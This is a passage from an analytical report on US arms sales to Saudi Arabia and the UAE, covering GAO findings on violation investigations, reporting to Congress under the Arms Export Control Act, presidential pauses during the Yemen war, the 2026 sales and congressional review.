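| Awaiting an action plan | 7 |

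GAO found that State had not completed an action plan for any of the nine cases that got past the first stage. The process had five full-time staff at the end of 2024, and officials estimated that a case took about 100 hours. At that rate, the 571 reports in the first stage alone would have taken five people almost six years.

State had not designed the system for a war on the scale of Gaza, and one source had submitted 472 incidents at once. Even so, incidents were probably underreported, because only US government staff could file reports. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, had counted more than 8,000 potential incidents in that war alone. GAO recommended that State find a way to accept allegations from outside the government. State replied that a public channel would be impractical with its resources, and unnecessary because groups could already pass information to their government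 contacts.

In December 2025 State told GAO that it had stopped implementing the guidance because no statute required it and State would not have the resources to carry it out effectively. In January 2026 the department said that it still tracked civilian harm to inform its reviews of new sales. State had therefore returned to roughly the position it defended in 2022, in which harm can influence later sales but there is no dedicated procedure for reaching a finding about a strike. GAO's recommendation on Yemen remains closed as implemented, based on the guidance that State has since abandoned.

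The standard for new sales has also loosened. In 2023 the Biden administration barred transfers if the buyer would more likely than not use the weapons for serious violations of international law. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in March 2025 and returned to a 2018 policy, which bars a transfer only if the United States knows that the buyer will use the weapons for such violations. The practical difference may be small, since the State Department had stopped no transfers under the stricter rule.

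The Pentagon's parallel effort to reduce civilian harm has shrunk too. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm mainly covered American operations but also included work with partners, such as assessing how well they protect civilians. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), an evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the plan's objectives in the previous year, though defence officials partly disputed this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers in May that nine of the ten people there who worked on reducing civilian harm had moved to other posts within the past year.

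## What happens when a violation is suspected

A report that a buyer has misused, lost or passed on US weapons should reach two email inboxes, one at the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) and one at the State Department. Under DSCA's manual, Pentagon staff must immediately report their suspicions to those inboxes or to the security cooperation office at the embassy. Anyone outside the Pentagon may also write to the inboxes. DSCA gives each report a tracking number, judges whether it is complete and credible, and gathers more information if necessary. State's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers, which also handles transfer requests, then investigates, decides what the United States should do, if anything, and reports to Congress "as necessary". The manual sets no deadline for the investigation.

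The best evidence of how this works in practice is an audit GAO published in September 2025, which covered incidents in government-to-government transfers from January 2019 to February 2025. The auditors analysed DSCA's tracker of suspected violations and chose 12 incidents for closer study, with a mix of violation types, open and closed cases, and cases that State had and had not reported to Congress. They asked to interview US military staff at all 12 embassies concerned, met staff from ten, and visited five countries.

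All the figures are worldwide and GAO does not name the countries, so the audit does not show how Saudi Arabia or the UAE fared. The 12 incidents are not a representative sample. The audit also excluded commercial sales, the larger channel for the UAE. John Lindsay-Poland, an arms-control campaigner, made the same point to The Intercept (2025) about US exports in general. But the office that GAO examined also handles Gulf cases, and its practices affect them too.

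### From the embassy to the tracker

DSCA's tracker contained 158 incidents in February 2025. Buyers had reported 15 of them, including losses, storage problems and modifications to weapons. State's staff cannot add incidents to the tracker. GAO found three incidents that people had reported directly to State but DSCA had never recorded.

Embassy staff probably never report other problems to the State Department. The manual requires them to report every potential violation, but State has not told them in writing which problems it wants reported, and its officials disagreed when GAO asked. One wanted to know about any failure to meet the storage rules for weapons under enhanced monitoring. Another thought the embassy could deal with a hole in a fence by itself. US officers in four countries said that if they saw the wrong kind of lock on a door, they might first ask the buyer to fix it.

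It is sensible to settle a problem with a lock informally, but a Pentagon official told GAO that officers might also not report badly secured night-vision devices, because a formal report could disrupt relations with the host government. If officers settle such problems informally, officials in Washington may be unable to tell a buyer with a dozen lapses from a buyer with none.

In 1990 a congressman's office heard an allegation that the UAE had passed American mortar fuses to Iraq. The US embassy relied on a faxed Emirati statement that the fuses had arrived and were for Emirati use only. When auditors asked to visit the warehouse in May 1991, the embassy declined to arrange it, citing political sensitivities. GAO's *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994) reports that embassy staff accounted for all the fuses in July 1992, which cleared the UAE 14 months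 after the auditors' request.

Reports can also stall between the embassy and State. In one case in the 2025 audit, DSCA, the regional command and the embassy spent more than a year gathering facts before they told State. GAO counted 17 incidents that were reported to State more than a month after DSCA heard of them.

### How State investigates

State officials told GAO that they look into every incident they hear about. They could not readily say how many they had reviewed since 2019 or what they had found. The tracker was the best record available, and almost half of its entries contained nothing about the status or result of State's investigation:

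| Information from State in the tracker | Open cases | Closed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| None | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Even where the tracker had some information, it often lacked a clear finding, such as whether the buyer had committed a violation. This was true of 30 of the 62 closed cases in the first row, which leaves 32 of the 105 closed cases with a clear result on record. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with State for more than three years.

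A blank entry can mean that State acted but did not record it, as in two cases where it had confirmed a violation and not updated the tracker. But GAO also found serious allegations that nobody had pursued. In April 2022, State received a report that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, yet the responsible official said he had not investigated it. A case from February 2020, about the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, was still open five years later, and the responsible official did not remember it.

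The office can work quickly. After a January 2023 report that a buyer had moved military vehicles between its own units, State questioned the embassy, read the agreements and consulted its lawyers. By March it had decided that the move was not a violation but that the buyer should correct it. State did more work on this case, in which the vehicles stayed within one government, than on the case of a missile that an adversary had obtained.

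GAO attributed the inconsistency partly to missing rules. State has no guidance on what an investigation must include or how long it may take, so officials design a new approach for each case. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual does not assign investigations to any office. The Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers took them over in about 2019, but in July 2024 the manual still listed a different office as responsible for reporting violations. A later revision removed that office without naming a replacement. The investigators also have other duties, and some had no access to the inbox for incident reports.

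State Department officials kept few official records, so they searched their old emails to answer GAO's questions. State could lose those emails when an official leaves. The officials also didn't consistently tell embassies what they had found. Staff at one embassy had heard nothing about their reports and assumed that State had found no violations. The same embassies assess whether a buyer can be trusted with its next purchase, so a buyer can benefit when State doesn't share its findings.

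The State Department could document its findings for only two of the 12 sampled incidents. In one, it confirmed that an unauthorised non-state group was using American vehicles. In the other, it cleared a buyer that had possibly used an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, because the sale contract had not clearly limited its use. That reasoning could also help a Gulf buyer whose contract contains only the standard list of permitted purposes.

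While State was investigating the 12 incidents, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners involved. At least one of the incidents turned out not to be a violation, and any regular buyer will sign new contracts during an investigation that takes years, but that is still a large amount to approve without knowing the outcome. In one case, officials were considering selling similar weapons to a partner they suspected of tampering with an American weapon in November 2023. State had not finished that investigation by February 2025.

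According to GAO, State responded to one transfer violation by pausing security assistance and redirecting millions of dollars it had planned to spend on the country. That penalty would have little effect on Saudi Arabia or the UAE, which pay for their own weapons. In another case, State confirmed that a partner had moved US-supplied fighter jets to bases that Washington had not approved, and sent the partner a letter.

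### What State must tell Congress

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, requires the President to report suspected violations to Congress. Under section 3(c), he must do so "promptly" when he receives information that a substantial violation of a buyer's promises about purpose, transfer or security "may have occurred". Section 3(e) covers only transfers, but of any size. If the President receives "any information" that a buyer has transferred a weapon without consent, he must report it "immediately" to the Speaker of the House and the foreign affairs committees. The President has delegated both duties to the Secretary of State.

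A violation can be substantial because of the quantities involved or, whatever the quantity, the gravity of the consequences, but the act doesn't specify a number. One missile in the hands of al-Qaeda could qualify, and so could a thousand rifles sold to a friendly neighbour. State officials told GAO that the judgement is subjective and that they might consider harm to the United States, the effect on foreign relations, the protection of technology and the buyer's earlier violations. However, the office has no consistent record of those violations.

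The words "may have occurred" in section 3(c) set a low threshold for reporting to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (2012), a report does not have to reach any conclusion. It need only state that the President has information pointing to a possible substantial violation by a particular country. State Department officials said, however, that they typically consider a report only after confirming a violation. They then consult the department's lawyers and send a memorandum to an under secretary, who decides whether the violation was substantial. Congress may therefore never hear about a case that the department leaves unfinished.

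State told Congress about only three violations in the six years that GAO studied, and judged all three to be non-substantial. It sent written reports on two, which involved vehicles in the hands of a hostile non-state group, and gave an informal briefing on the third, which involved poorly secured equipment. For one of the vehicle cases, the decision and the report took 30 weeks.

The 158 incidents are allegations, some about matters as small as a lock, and the act does not require reports on minor purpose or security violations, so the gap between 158 incidents and three reports does not measure how much State concealed. But State had no record of deciding whether 11 of the 12 sampled incidents met the legal criteria. Officials also could not confirm that they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers in the tracker. Any failure to report these would be harder to excuse,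 because section 3(e) has no exemption for small transfers. State once had a written procedure, in a 1993 memorandum, for sending these decisions to the under secretary. Staff had attached the memorandum to one of the three cases they reported, but the officials GAO interviewed had not heard of it.

Congressional committees can also request information about findings that the law requires the executive branch to report. Under the Foreign Assistance Act, the executive branch may not refuse such a request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020). However, a committee would first need some reason to think a finding existed.

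GAO made six recommendations, and State agreed with all of them:

- Tell DSCA and embassies which incidents to report, and how quickly.
- Set required steps and deadlines for investigations.
- Name the responsible office in the Foreign Affairs Manual.
- Record the status and findings of each investigation.
- Share them with DSCA, embassies and other agencies.
- Write procedures for deciding whether to report an incident to Congress, and record each decision.

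GAO still listed all six changes as open in April 2026. As The Intercept noted, GAO cannot force a department to act. In its written reply, State linked several of the changes to additional resources, and a shortage of resources was one of its reasons for abandoning the civilian harm guidance in December 2025. None of the six changes would require State to hold up a sale while it investigates.

### How a buyer loses eligibility

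Only the President or Congress can declare a buyer ineligible. The Obama administration's Executive Order 13637 (2013) delegated much of the President's authority under section 3 to the Secretary of State but kept for the President the powers to declare a buyer ineligible and to restore its eligibility. Congress can make its own finding by joint resolution, which the President can veto. A buyer can regain eligibility once the President determines that the violation has stopped and receives satisfactory assurances that it will not happen again.

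The penalties in section 3(c) depend on which promise the buyer broke and how it pays:

| Substantial violation | US credits and loan guarantees | Cash sales and deliveries on past sales |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Barred | Barred, unless the President issues a waiver |
| Transfer | Barred | Not barred |
| Security | Barred | Not barred |

Gulf governments pay cash, so only the penalty in the first row would affect their purchases. Section 3(c) bans cash sales only when weapons are used for an unauthorised purpose. If the President had found that the UAE substantially violated its agreement by handing armoured vehicles to Yemeni militias, the UAE would have lost only credits and guarantees, which it does not rely on. The Congressional Research Service describes the ban on sales more broadly, but it summarises section 3(c) together with a similar rule in the Foreign Assistance Act. An administration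 could still refuse new sales to punish an illegal transfer, but the law would not require it to.

The President can waive the ban on cash sales and deliveries by certifying to Congress that stopping them would have a "significant adverse impact on United States security". Section 3(c) has no matching waiver for credits and guarantees, so the exception favours buyers rich enough to pay cash.

If a President found that Saudi Arabia had used American bombs in Yemen for an unauthorised purpose, he could sign the waiver the same day and the kingdom could keep buying bombs. Congress could prevent this by passing a joint resolution finding a violation. The waiver is then unavailable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025). If the President vetoed the resolution, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

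The President can also get around a ban by using the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets him make up to $750 million of Foreign Military Sales a year regardless of the Arms Export Control Act if he determines that a sale is vital to national security and consults Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no legal authority to make a buyer return weapons it has already received, even if a violation is found.

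### How often the United States has found a violation

Between 1976, when Congress passed the current version of the act, and March 2012, neither the President nor Congress formally determined that any buyer had committed a substantial violation. That is the conclusion of the Congressional Research Service, which describes the main cases in which the question arose:

| Buyer and suspected misuse | Did the administration say a violation "may" have occurred? | Consequence |
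|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Cyprus, 1974 | No; President and Congress disagreed | Congress imposed an embargo, partly lifted it in 1975 and let the President end it in 1978 |
| Indonesia, East Timor, 1975 | No | Hold on new contracts until mid-1976, while deliveries continued |
| Israel, Lebanon, 1978 and 1979 | Yes, both times | None |
| Israel, raid on an Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Yes | Delay of about two months in deliveries of 16 fighter jets |
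| Argentina, Falkland Islands, 1982 | Yes | Suspension of deliveries for five months |
| Israel, cluster bombs in Lebanon, 1982 | Yes | Ban on new cluster bomb exports until 1988 |

Turkey suffered the heaviest penalty, but Congress imposed it through ordinary legislation before the 1976 act. US administrations cleared Israel in two other cases, the 1976 rescue of hostages at Entebbe and the 1985 bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis.

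All these cases involved military operations that Washington could hardly miss. The consequences did not require a formal finding, because the President can suspend deliveries or refuse new orders on foreign policy grounds. This probably explains why formal findings are rare. A suspension is easy to lift, whereas a finding would commit the President to a public accusation and to conditions for restoring sales.

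The record is less complete after 2012. State reported no substantial violation from 2019 to early 2025, the period GAO audited, but neither study covers the years between 2012 and 2019.

The United States reported Saudi Arabia to Congress under section 3 for sending Iraq 300 American 2,000-pound bombs in February 1986, during the Iran-Iraq war. US policy at the time was to arm neither side. The Saudis said they had mixed the bombs into another shipment by accident. State told Congress that this was a small quantity of unsophisticated weapons, according to GAO's 1994 report, although the bombs weighed 600,000 pounds in total.

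The administration was about to start delivering $3.5 billion of radar aircraft to the kingdom. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that officials feared the bombs would jeopardise that sale. A secret State Department cable reminded Washington that the law required a prompt report. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee received a classified letter in August 1986, six months after the transfer.

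The State Department notified the committee of two more Saudi cases in March 1992. Syrian and Bangladeshi troops had taken home American equipment from Saudi stocks after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Saudis Gave Military Gear to 3 Countries* (1992). The department's spokesman called the notification prompt in all three cases, JTA reported, although the last two notifications came about a year after the war.

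Two administration officials and a diplomat close to the Saudis told the Los Angeles Times that the Reagan administration had secretly approved the transfer to Iraq. The State Department denied that the Saudis had obtained the required approval. The newspaper's *Kuwait, Saudis Supplied Iraq With U.S. Arms* reports that GAO investigators found no evidence of authorisation but had not concentrated on the role of US officials. If the sources were right, the administration reported Saudi Arabia for a transfer it had itself approved.

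The same article names Kuwait as another source of American arms for Iraq. GAO's public report describes a 1984 allegation that an unnamed Middle Eastern country had sent anti-tank missiles to Iraq. State protested to that government over the allegation but later said it had not found it credible. The Saudi bombs were the only transfer to Iraq that State said it had reported.

Saudi Arabia did not lose its eligibility over any of the three transfers. Each time, it told the United States that the transfer was inadvertent and would not happen again. The act requires such an assurance only from a buyer already declared ineligible.

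## Sales paused by presidents over Yemen and the Khashoggi killing

A President can pause an arms sale without finding that the buyer has broken a promise. Presidents did this several times during the Yemen war, partly because of civilian casualties, according to GAO. A pause does not affect the buyer's eligibility, and the same President or the next one can lift it at any time.

### How a pause works

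The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) permits sales but does not require them, so an administration can step in at any point before the buyer has the weapons:

- **Before notification.** The State Department leaves the buyer's request undecided or delays notifying Congress. A large sale cannot go ahead without that notice, and State does not have to announce the delay.
- **At the licence stage.** For a direct commercial sale, State withholds the company's export licence.
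- **After the contract.** The government holds up deliveries, as it did with the UAE's armoured vehicles in 2019. Suspending the contract itself is also possible but brings termination costs.
- **During operations.** The US military stops providing a service, such as refuelling, with immediate effect.

The stage at which a president pauses a sale affects how long an air force at war can keep up its bombing. Suppose Saudi Arabia has 1,000 guided bombs and drops 200 a month. A signed contract will bring it another 2,000 at 100 a month, and it has asked to buy 3,000 more. If the President freezes only the new request, the air force can keep up its pace for ten months and then continue at half that pace for another ten. If he also stops deliveries, it will run out in five months at its current pace.

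In January 2021 Saudi Arabia had $126.6 billion of active Foreign Military Sales (FMS) cases, according to State Department figures in GAO's report, and the UAE had $29.3 billion that June. By the time of the audit, the Pentagon had collected only a third of the value of the Saudi agreements signed in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Payments don't match deliveries exactly, but much of what Saudi Arabia had ordered had probably not yet been delivered. A pause that covered only new munitions sales let most of this trade continue.

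### The 2016 hold on guided munitions

The Obama administration held back guided munitions from Saudi Arabia in 2016, after the bombing of a funeral hall in Sana'a that October. The Trump administration reversed the hold in 2017.

Sales figures give only weak evidence of the pause's effect. Missiles accounted for none of the value of new FMS agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE in fiscal year 2017, compared with 34 percent over the seven years that GAO studied. But that category includes air-defence missiles, and one large contract can change a year's figures. The total for the two countries then rose to $14.7 billion in fiscal year 2018, the highest of the seven years, so a buyer that could wait for the next president lost little.

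The reversal also came before anyone could show that Saudi targeting had permanently improved. The State Department's former adviser, whose work ended in April 2017, described only temporary progress, and the school bus strike happened the year after the reversal.

### The end of refuelling in 2018

The United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft for the Yemen war in November 2018. Refuelling had been the main form of American logistical support. In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, the Pentagon authorised at least $379 million in logistical support for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including one order for nearly $104 million. Flight services, which include flying hours for refuelling, made up 71 percent of the total. All this support was worth less than 1 percent of the value of Foreign Military Sales agreements in the same years.

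Refuelling mattered more to the air war than its price suggests, because it let jets stay in the air, wait for targets to appear and strike at short notice. State's former adviser blamed such strikes for most of the civilian casualties the coalition caused. Ending the refuelling flights could therefore have reduced these strikes, but GAO does not report whether it did.

The reason for the decision is uncertain. GAO describes it as a mutual agreement with Saudi Arabia. DeCamp (2026), in *US Resumes Refueling Saudi Fighter Jets for Yemen War After Eight Years*, an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, notes that it came several months after the school bus strike. The timing is consistent with a response to the strike, and even more so with a response to the Khashoggi killing, but neither account establishes that either event caused the decision.

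The certifications Congress had required that August gave the United States a reason to stop the flights if the coalition failed to meet the requirements. But the two governments ended the flights after State had certified that the coalition was meeting them. In GAO's account, nobody set out what Saudi Arabia would have to do to get the service back.

### The response to the Khashoggi killing

Washington responded to the killing of Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018 with sanctions and visa bans on individuals, which do not stop a government from buying weapons. The AECA's penalties did not apply because the killing did not violate its rules on the purposes for which US weapons may be used, their transfer or their security. To stop a sale in response, the Trump administration would have had to do so as a matter of policy.

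The Trump administration chose to keep selling arms after the killing, and seven months later, in May 2019, it declared an emergency to speed up Gulf sales. GAO reports that the value of new FMS agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE fell in fiscal years 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021. It does not list fiscal year 2019, which began in the month of the killing. The list may be incomplete, because the value peaked in 2018 and so cannot have risen in 2019. Officials also negotiate large contracts over several years, so a political shock might not affect the figures immediately. Still, these figures do not show a sharp break.

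Khashoggi's killing may have influenced later decisions by making members of Congress more hostile to arms sales to Saudi Arabia. But State told GAO that two munitions sales were paused under President Biden because of civilian harm.

### Biden's line between offensive and defensive weapons

On 4 February 2021 President Joe Biden announced that he intended to end US support for offensive operations in Yemen. State Department officials told GAO that they then tried to distinguish offensive from defensive operations when deciding on new sales. They paused the two munitions sales and continued to approve sales of weapons they considered defensive.

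The State Department had no specific definition of "offensive" or "defensive" weapons. Officials said they considered the threats to Saudi Arabia's borders and infrastructure. That test depends more on the buyer's situation than on the weapon, so the same bomb could count as offensive in a quiet year and defensive after a missile attack on a Saudi oil terminal.

The AMRAAM air-to-air missile is the clearest example of a permitted weapon. The State Department approved its sale to Saudi Arabia in November 2021, and some members of Congress tried to block it. The White House responded in December that the missiles defend against aerial attacks from across the border and do not engage ground targets. It said the sale was fully consistent with Biden's pledge because Saudi Arabia needed to defend itself against Houthi air attacks.

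This was a strong argument for that weapon, because a missile that cannot hit a building could not be used to repeat the funeral hall bombing, whatever the buyer intended. Refusing to sell ordinary bombs was also a more reliable way to prevent misuse than selling them on a promise not to misuse them, since inspectors learn little about what happens to such bombs after a sale.

The distinction between offensive and defensive is harder to apply to support. A mechanic who repairs a fighter jet does not control whether it is next used to intercept a drone or bomb a village, and fuel, radios and much intelligence can also be used for either purpose. Even a purely defensive weapon can help an offensive a little, by freeing other aircraft and crews from guarding the border.

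The Biden administration lifted the Saudi restriction in August 2024, three and a half years after the President announced it. A truce had largely stopped the bombing in Yemen for more than two years, and a month before the restriction was lifted, the Pentagon had reported progress in Saudi strike planning. Both were reasonable grounds for relaxing the policy, although there had been little bombing since the truce to test that progress.

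### New sales for a renewed war

A new arms package for Saudi Arabia followed in 2025, and the war resumed the next summer. On 13 July 2026 an airstrike hit Sana'a airport as a plane brought a Houthi delegation back from Iran. Accounts differ on who carried it out. Naharnet's *US approves nearly $2 billion in weapons sales to Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, attributes the strike to the Yemeni government and says the Houthis blamed Riyadh. DeCamp's *US Ramps Up Intelligence, Targeting Support for Saudi Arabia’s War in Yemen* (2026) attributes it to Saudi Arabia and cites an Axios report that President Trump had approved the strike. The Houthis fired missiles at an airport in the southern Saudi city of Abha the same day.

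The strikes that followed are not in doubt. On 24 July the Saudi-led coalition announced that it had hit Houthi sites in Hodeida, a Red Sea port, after attacks on Saudi ships, according to an AFP report in the South China Morning Post, *Saudi strikes Houthi sites in Yemen as conflict flares* (2026). A Yemeni security source listed a naval base and a military camp on Kamaran Island among the targets. Xinhua's *Airstrikes hit Houthi military sites in N. Yemen* (2026) reported that the coalition said it had avoided civilian infrastructure, while Houthi television said the strikes had hit telecommunications facilities and injured a woman on Kamaran.

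Saudi Arabia had a good claim to self-defence that July. The Houthis had declared a blockade of Saudi shipping, attacked oil tankers and fired at an airport inside the kingdom. Self-defence is a permitted purpose, but that does not mean each strike hit a lawful target.

Washington responded by approving more weapons. On 15 July, two days after the airport strike, the State Department announced the $1.96 billion sale of up to 20,000 Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System guided rockets and their warheads. On 4 September it approved the $5 billion sale of bombs and guidance kits. *US approves $5.75bn JDAM-ER, tank engine sales to Saudi Arabia* (Singsit, 2026) identifies the bombs as JDAM-ERs, a longer-range version of the guided bomb. A separate sale of tank engines accounted for the other $750 million of the $5.75 billion total.

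State justified both munitions sales in the language of defence. Gulf News' *US approves $5b sale of bombs to Saudi Arabia*, another AFP report, quotes its reason for the September sale. The table compares these statements with the one on air-to-air missiles in 2021:

| Weapon | Official justification | Can it hit targets on the ground? |
|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missiles, November 2021 | Defence against aerial attacks from across the border | No, according to the White House |
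| Guided rockets, July 2026 | "Strengthening its homeland defense" | Yes |
| Bombs and guidance kits, September 2026 | Better "airborne defense capability" and homeland defence | Yes, that is their main use |

The rockets have both defensive and offensive uses. AFP described the sale as a boost to Saudi air defences, but also quoted the US Navy calling the weapon "an inexpensive way to destroy targets while limiting collateral damage" in close combat. A guided bomb is more clearly offensive, because it cannot intercept a missile in flight. It can help defend Saudi territory by destroying launchers or depots, which means bombing Yemen. That may be a legitimate use, but a definition of "defensive" that includes it would have allowed nearly everything the Saudi air force dropped between 2015 and 2022.

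Neither AFP report mentions a condition on how Saudi Arabia may use the weapons. The contracts will still include the standard promises about the weapons' purpose, transfer and security. If the Pentagon's 2019 policy on targeting skills still applies, officials can check before delivery whether the Saudis have the right software and staff for estimating collateral damage. But they would have no routine way to check whether the Saudis used that software and staff before a strike.

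The two sales could supply more than 30,000 guided weapons, which is more than the number of airstrikes the UN estimates the coalition carried out from 2015 to August 2021. One strike can use several weapons, and many of those sold may sit in storage for years. Most will also arrive too late for the present fighting, but a government that knows replacements are coming can use its existing stock more freely.

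### The return of refuelling and targeting support

American forces also resumed the kind of help that presidents had withdrawn in 2018 and 2021. By September more than 100 US military advisers were in Saudi Arabia to assist with intelligence and targeting, according to a CNN report that DeCamp cites. One official put the number at 200. Another official confirmed that US Central Command had set up a task force to provide this help, according to The Straits Times' *US task force aiding Saudis with intel, planning support* (2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had reportedly asked Trump for direct US intervention, and Trump had refused.

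By then the fighting had turned against the Saudis' allies. That month the Houthis captured much of Yemen's south-western coast, and US Central Command expanded its advice to Saudi Arabia. In October, Al-Monitor's *US quietly aids Saudi Arabia’s Yemen campaign with intel, refueling* (2026) reported that American advisers were helping Saudi commanders analyse intelligence on Houthi positions while Saudi Arabia directed an offensive by pro-government forces. Two of its sources said US tankers were refuelling Saudi fighters on patrol against missiles from Yemen.

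The refuelling could count as defensive under Biden's distinction if the tankers serve only those patrols. But a fighter that has refuelled on patrol can be sent to bomb a target, and American tankers free Saudi ones for other missions. The intelligence work is harder to justify as defensive because it supports an offensive.

This help also weakens one of the government's main excuses for not investigating airstrikes. In 2022 Pentagon officials told GAO that the vast majority of Saudi operations took place without American oversight, because of policy, legal or congressional limits on US involvement. Officers who help analyse Houthi positions should know more about why the Saudis choose certain targets. They may not see every strike, but the State Department can now ask them what they know.

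The war was still going on at the end of November. Arab News' *Yemen war can end ‘tomorrow’ if Houthis sit at negotiation table* (2026) reported that a coalition spokesman had promised to maintain military pressure until the Houthis negotiated. A day later the Houthis announced that they had sent Riyadh a seven-point ceasefire proposal through Oman, which included an end to attacks on civilian infrastructure. Saudi Arabia had not yet replied, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*. An Associated Press photograph in the same article shows a home in Sana'a damaged in air raids on a residential neighbourhood, but the caption does not identify the aircraft or the bombs.

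### Whether the pauses changed Saudi conduct

Supporters of the pauses can point out that Saudi Arabia agreed to a truce in 2022, the year after Biden restricted its munitions, and that the bombing largely stopped. The coalition had also made some reforms on American advice, such as the changes to its rules of engagement that State reported in 2018. In October 2021, US Air Forces Central Command told GAO that Saudi operators were showing more "tactical patience" in both planned and urgent strikes.

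The sequence of events suggests that the pauses did little to reduce the bombing. After Biden's announcement, the coalition still answered Houthi advances in 2021 with airstrikes on Sana'a. Most of the coalition's other members had reduced their part in the war by that April, and the UN mediated the truce. Fighting also stayed low for almost two years after the United States lifted the restriction. If the pause had been the main restraint on Saudi Arabia, the bombing should have resumed sooner. When it did resume, Houthi attacks and a regional war were more obvious causes than American arms policy.

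The timing of the reforms also does not match the pauses. The UAE's contract for training in targeting took effect in August 2019 and Saudi Arabia's in January 2020, long after Obama's hold had ended and before Biden's began. The Pentagon's 2019 policy is a likelier reason for the Saudi purchase, but it cannot be the reason for the Emirati one, because the UAE signed before the policy existed.

US training and advice for the Saudi military also shrank by 2021. The Pentagon's legal institute taught the laws of war at the Saudi War College once a year from 2017 to 2020, then ended its work with the kingdom in fiscal year 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted it. Three resident advisers, including one for legal affairs, started work at the Saudi defence ministry in 2020. Two had left by September 2021, and an amended contract provided for no replacements. GAO does not attribute these departures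 to Biden's policy. An administration that wants a partner to use weapons more safely has to decide whether to keep advisers in place while it withholds bombs.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it does not change the buyer's behaviour, because it keeps American weapons out of strikes that Washington does not want to support. The effect depends on how long the buyer's stock lasts and whether the buyer can get weapons elsewhere. Saudi Arabia has been adding partners, including Turkey and Pakistan, with which it signed a defence pact in the summer of 2026, according to Gulf News.

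If the aim is to change behaviour, the buyer needs to know what would end the pause. The best-defined conditions were in two narrower cases, over paperwork for night-vision devices and the whereabouts of armoured vehicles:

| Pause | Measurable condition for ending it | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Night-vision sales to the Saudi defence ministry, 2011 | The ministry had to submit a security plan | Yes, in about three months |
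| Guided munitions for Saudi Arabia, 2016–2017 | None in GAO's account | No test to meet; a new President reversed the hold |
| Refuelling of coalition aircraft, 2018–2026 | None for resuming it in GAO's account | No test to meet; flights resumed during a new war |
| Armoured vehicles for the UAE, 2019–2020 | The US investigation had to finish | Yes, but State did not publish its findings |
| Munitions for Saudi Arabia, 2021–2024 | None in GAO's 2022 account | No test to meet; the truce had held for over two years |

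## Holds, votes and emergency waivers in Congress

Congress has three ways to stop or change an arms sale the President wants to make. Senior committee members can ask for a delay before the President formally proposes the sale. During the notice period, both chambers can pass a joint resolution blocking it. At any time before delivery, Congress can also forbid the sale or attach conditions to it through ordinary legislation. The request for a delay rests on custom alone, while the other two methods have the force of law but normally need the President's signature.

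### Holds during committee review

The State Department shows large proposed sales to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before formally notifying Congress. The practice began with a commitment in a February 1976 Pentagon letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Since 2012 State has called it "tiered review" and has given the committees 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the buyer. The exchanges are confidential, so the buyer avoids a public dispute.

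A committee leader who is not satisfied can place a hold. No law prevents State from sending the formal notice anyway, but it generally does not, probably because it needs the same committees for its nominations and legislation. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes holds as one of the few practical ways for Congress to intervene. A hold does not need a majority and has no fixed time limit, so one senator can delay a sale for months.

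The committees review only sales large enough to require formal notice. For Gulf buyers the thresholds are $14 million and $50 million, the same as for third-party transfers, and $200 million for construction. The first two figures date from 1981, and Congress had not changed them by March 2026. Prices have more than tripled since 1981, so those two thresholds now cover smaller purchases, in real terms, than Congress originally intended.

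### Why a veto usually decides the matter

Once formal notice of a Gulf sale arrives, Congress has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, including any days in recess. In the Senate, the minority can force a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported on a resolution within ten days, a supporter can move to take it out of committee (a motion to discharge). The Arms Export Control Act gives House members no such motion, so the majority on the Foreign Affairs Committee can prevent a floor vote by leaving the resolution in committee.

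A resolution to block a sale that passes both chambers goes to the President, who proposed the sale and will almost certainly veto the resolution. Overriding the veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The President can therefore save a sale with the support of 34 senators, even if every member of the House opposes it.

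Congress came closest to blocking a Gulf sale in 1986. That April, President Ronald Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 Stinger launchers with 600 reloads. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May but told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers. Two weeks later 66 senators voted to override the veto, one short of the number needed, and the sale of the Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead. Dropping the Stingers, the weapon most useful to a terrorist, may well have won Reagan the deciding vote.

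### Conditions written into law

Congress can also add conditions to a larger bill, such as the annual defence authorisation act. A President who dislikes the conditions must then accept them or veto the whole bill. If Congress waits until the two governments have signed a contract, cancelling it can damage relations and leave the United States liable for breaking it.

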